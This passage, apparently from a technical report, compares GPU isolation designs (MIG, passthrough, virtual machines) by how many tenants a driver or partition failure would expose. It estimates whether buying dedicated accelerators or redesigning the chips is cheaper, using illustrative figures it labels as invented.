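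Only encryption improves the last column, and only for exposure. The capability design looks weak because its driver still handles every tenant's work. Running one copy of the driver for each accelerator would reduce 8 / 8 to 2 / 2, but Metzger and colleagues did not test that. Moving the driver out of the kernel also makes it harder for an attacker to reach the host. The counts don't include this benefit because they assume that no attack spreads.

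That assumption matters most when an accelerator fails. If an attack like GPUBreach also works against MIG, the number of tenants exposed in a container deployment rises from two to eight, because the attacker can take over the shared driver. With passthrough, it should stay at one.

If all eight tenants instead shared one model server to batch their requests, a compromised scheduler or worker would expose all eight in any of these designs.

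### Is it cheaper to buy more accelerators?

Some operators would rather buy more accelerators than wait for better isolation between tenants. Stark and colleagues note that AWS rented out only whole GPUs and let customers control the drivers, although some GPUs could already be divided. A large model fills one or more GPUs anyway, so its owner pays nothing extra for exclusive use.

For small models, the table allows a rough estimate of the price. Passthrough needs four more accelerators than MIG with virtual machines. At $4 an hour each, they cost $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year, which is $17,500 for each tenant. In return, the operator avoids the risks m and g, the yearly probabilities that the Virtual GPU Manager or one GPU's partition fails. The earlier formulas put the difference in expected loss at 8 × (m + g). If m and g add up to 1%, an invented figure, that is 0.08 tenants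 a year:

**cost per exposure avoided = $140,000 ÷ 0.08 = $1.75 million**

Whole accelerators are worth the price if exposing one tenant would cost more than that threshold. A bank or a hospital might well expect a loss that large, but a small company that uses an open model to summarise public documents probably would not. If m and g add up to only 0.1%, the threshold rises to $17.5 million.

Closing the gaps in silicon, by contrast, is mostly a one-time expense, incurred when a manufacturer designs the chip. If the work cost $500 million, also an invented figure, it would equal one year's rent on the four extra accelerators for each of about 3,600 servers like this one. If the new protection slowed the four shared accelerators by 2%, each server would lose about $2,800 worth of output a year, one-fiftieth of the rent on four more. The industry as a whole could therefore save money by improving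 the chips, provided the improved chips separated tenants as well as whole accelerators do.

But a single operator cannot make that choice. The chip maker would pay for the design, while operators would keep much of the saving by buying fewer chips. Operators also need to protect the GPUs they already own, and dedicated hardware is the cheaper way to do that in the near term whenever the tenant is large or the data are sensitive.

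Tenants with dedicated accelerators still depend on the same hypervisor, network and management keys. Removing the hypervisor as a common point of failure requires giving each tenant a whole server. With eight GPUs per server, eight tenants would need 64 GPUs, which would cost $256 an hour in total, compared with $32 if each tenant had one GPU.

Dedicated hardware is hardest to justify for services with thousands of small customers on the same model. These services are cheap because they batch requests across customers. Separate accelerators would remove that saving, and MIG partitions would remove much of it. The remaining option is to isolate customers from each other inside the shared model server and its GPU, which would require the sub-page grants and fast revocation that no data-centre GPU yet provides.
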